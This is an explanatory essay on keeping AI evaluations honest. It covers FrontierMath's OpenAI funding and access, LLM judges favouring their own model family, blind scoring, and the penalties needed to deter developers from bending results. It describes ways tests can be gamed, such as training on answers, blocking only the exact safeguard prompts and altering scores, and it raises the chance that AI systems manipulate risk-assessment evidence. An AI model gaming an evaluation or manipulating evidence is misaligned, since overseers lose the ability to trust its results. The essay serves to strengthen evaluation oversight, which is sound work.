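A secret test has to stay secret while people write it, store it, run it and score it. School staff in Chicago and Atlanta could access exam papers before the test. With AI models, even running a test can expose it, because questions sent to a model over the internet go to the developer's servers.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, shows why it also matters who owns a test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it with funding from OpenAI, whose models were among those it would test. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint on the forum LessWrong, most people who wrote problems thought the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. The complaint's writer had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the answers and used them to check its models.

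Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of this. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved, which OpenAI gave only as it prepared to announce its o3 model, after Epoch AI had launched the benchmark. Many contributors hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI said it should have been more open with them and promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future. Our World in Data now mentions OpenAI's funding when it presents FrontierMath scores.

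None of this shows that OpenAI trained a model on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out. They didn't know they had reason to ask until the disclosure, and they couldn't have an independent group repeat the test unless OpenAI agreed.

The 50 withheld solutions are a useful but rough check. A model that had learned the other 250 answers should do better on those problems than on the 50. But if a model solves about half of each set, chance alone will often produce a gap of several points, and a gap would have to be about 15 points to be fairly convincing. OpenAI would also still have the 50 questions and could hire mathematicians to solve them.

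An evaluator should own the test questions outright, because a developer that has seen them can distort the result. On a maths benchmark, the developer would be tempted to raise its score. On a safeguard test, it could block the exact prompts and leave similar ones alone. The temptation is subtler on a capability test, where a developer that knows the tasks also knows which tools a model would need and can leave them out. The evaluator should also be free to pass the questions to another evaluator and to name whoever paid for them.

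Even a well-kept test becomes less useful over time, because each use gives the developer another look at it. The school district that changed its maths test in 1987 had lost most of the benefit within three years. Evaluators can write new questions for every release, but then they can't easily compare models, since a lower score may just mean harder questions. Repeating some old questions alongside the new ones helps evaluators tell a weaker result from a harder test. Without that overlap, the test's owner can also use the change of questions as an opportunity to move the threshold, as many states did between 2005 and 2009.

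### Hiding the examinee from the scorer

New York's teachers knew whose paper they were scoring and how many points it needed, and blind scoring hides both. Central scoring hid most pupils' identities, but it also changed who did the scoring, so its success doesn't show what blind scoring achieves by itself.

For an AI evaluation, someone could remove the model's name from each transcript, mix in transcripts from older models and competitors, and add a few planted cases of obvious misbehaviour to check that the scorers are paying attention. The scorers would finish before anyone added up the results. Hiding the model's identity would work less well for conclusions such as Anthropic's about novel weapons, because the people weighing all the evidence will know which model it is about.

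Even when a machine scores answers blind, people can change them beforehand, as some school staff did in Chicago. Automated scoring of AI transcripts needs protection against the same tampering, such as software that sends every transcript straight to the scorer and keeps a copy the developer can't edit.

Software can easily check whether a model found the right password but not whether it misled someone, so evaluators increasingly give the second job to another language model. They write a rubric describing what counts as misbehaviour, and the judge model reads each transcript with the rubric and returns a label or a score, often with reasons. People then check some of the labels by hand. A judge model can score thousands of transcripts and isn't under pressure from colleagues to reach a particular result, but whoever writes the rubric still decides how strict it is.

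### When a model scores its sibling

Judge models have biases of their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that in early research, judge models agreed closely with human scorers but were also swayed by the order and length of answers, and favored their own answers.

That preference is tricky to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with "gold" judgements that stand in for an answer's true quality:

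bias = judge's score for its own answers − gold score for the same answers

A judge that gives its own answers 8.0 on average and other models' answers 7.0 looks biased by a full point. If the gold score for its own answers is 7.8, the bias is only 0.2.

For safety tests, how a model scores related models is more relevant than how it scores itself, since a developer will often have one of its models judge another. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score models from their own family higher, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Judges' bias in favour of their own answers was about as large as the 0.02 difference between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and one small Llama model scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

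*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often each judge preferred a smaller model from its own family with how often other judges preferred that model. The Gemma judge preferred its family's model 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, and the Qwen judge 2.8 points less often. Llama judges therefore showed family bias in one study and not in the other, so a developer can't infer that its own judge is fair from a test of a different version on a different task.

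These biases are small, and neither study measured verdicts on dangerous behaviour, but a small bias can decide a close result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and an unrelated judge flags 45 of them while a sibling model flags 40. If the limit is 4.2% of transcripts, the model fails with the first judge, at 4.5%, and passes with the second, at 4.0%.

A judge from the same developer may also share the blind spots of the model it is scoring, which could do more harm than favouritism. Models from one company are trained on much of the same data, so if training has led a model to treat hiding a minor error as acceptable, the judge may treat it the same way and not report it. Once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, Anthropic's policy also recommends considering whether they have manipulated the evidence.

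Removing names from the transcripts may not help much, because a model can respond to a familiar style. *Beyond the Surface* identifies writing style and the judge's own later training as influences on the bias. A better check is to have judges from several developers score every model, as *Who Judges Matters* does. With invented figures for the share of transcripts that each judge counts as misbehaviour:

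| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 3% | 5% |
| Judge from B | 4% | 4% |

A's judge scores A's model a point more leniently than B's judge does, and B's model a point more harshly. This suggests favouritism, because a judge that was lenient overall would find less misbehaviour in both models. The figures can't show which judge is responsible, so people would have to score a sample themselves to find out. *Who Judges Matters* also cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, so a judge from another company may be less independent than it looks. Developers may reasonably refuse to send dangerous biology transcripts to a competitor, but they could run a downloadable model as the judge on their own computers.

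### Re-scoring at random

Random re-scoring works partly by making people expect a check. Suppose bending a result is worth G to a developer, because it avoids a delay or an expensive safeguard. An outsider checks the result with probability p and notices the problem with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty of F. On average, bending the result earns

G − (p × d × F)

Honesty earns nothing extra, so bending the result doesn't pay if

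p × d × F > G

If a favourable verdict is worth $50 million, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of a check | Chance of noticing | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $2.5 billion |
| 20% | 60% | $417 million |
| 100% | 60% | $83 million |
| 100% | 95% | $53 million |

Gujarat's back-checks covered 20% of readings, but major AI evaluations are few enough that an outsider could check every one, using a random sample of transcripts from each. If the check comes before release, a developer that fails it also loses the $50 million, so the penalty in the second row can fall to $367 million. The Illinois law caps the penalty for a first skipped audit at $1 million. With the odds in that row, that penalty would deter only gains below $120,000.

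Re-scoring a sample is often less likely to reveal altered scores than it seems. Suppose a developer changes 20 scores out of 2,000, and an outsider re-scores 200. The sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. But if honest scorers disagree about 5% of transcripts, it will also include about ten honest disagreements, and the two or so altered scores won't stand out. Re-scoring all 2,000 would produce about 100 honest disagreements, which should roughly cancel out, leaving a net difference of ten or so in either direction. The 20 altered scores all favour the developer, so they would shift the balance just enough to look suspicious. A log of every change to a score would expose them much sooner.

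Checks also need consequences. Chicago's routine retests had almost never led to discipline, so teachers who knew this had little reason to fear them.

### Penalties that depend on reputation

A voluntary scheme usually has no fine, so F is whatever the developer loses when customers, staff, investors and regulators find out. They may not find out. If R is the damage from public exposure and q is the chance that a finding becomes public, the condition becomes

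p × d × q × R > G

Suppose exposure for bending a result would cost a developer $1 billion, there is a 20% chance that someone checks the result, and a check has a 60% chance of catching the problem. If half of such findings become public, the expected cost is $60 million, enough to outweigh a gain of $50 million. If redactions and quiet withdrawals reduce the share made public to one in five, the expected cost falls to $24 million, and the developer profits from bending the result. The cost of exposure, R, may also be small if the public assumes that every developer bends results.

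Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, so they could find a missed deadline but would not re-score a lenient verdict.

Employees may be a better deterrent. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises not to retaliate, and doesn't let non-disparagement agreements stop them from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk report. If each had an independent 1% chance of spotting and reporting a distorted conclusion, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true figure is probably lower. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group to protect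 sensitive information, and the rest of those staff now get a version with a few redactions.

If penalties are heavy and the scheme is voluntary, an honest developer might sensibly decline to take part, because reviewers make mistakes. With a penalty of $417 million, a 20% chance of a check and a 2% chance that the reviewer wrongly condemns an honest result, an honest developer would expect to lose about $1.7 million per evaluation. A careful second review before any penalty would reduce that risk, and a legal duty to take part would stop companies from leaving.

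The calculation also assumes that the developer knows it is bending the result. Many of the teachers in New York and England probably thought they were being fair, and people who think they are being fair don't weigh a penalty against a gain. Re-scoring can still correct their results, as moderation does, if the outsider's score replaces theirs.
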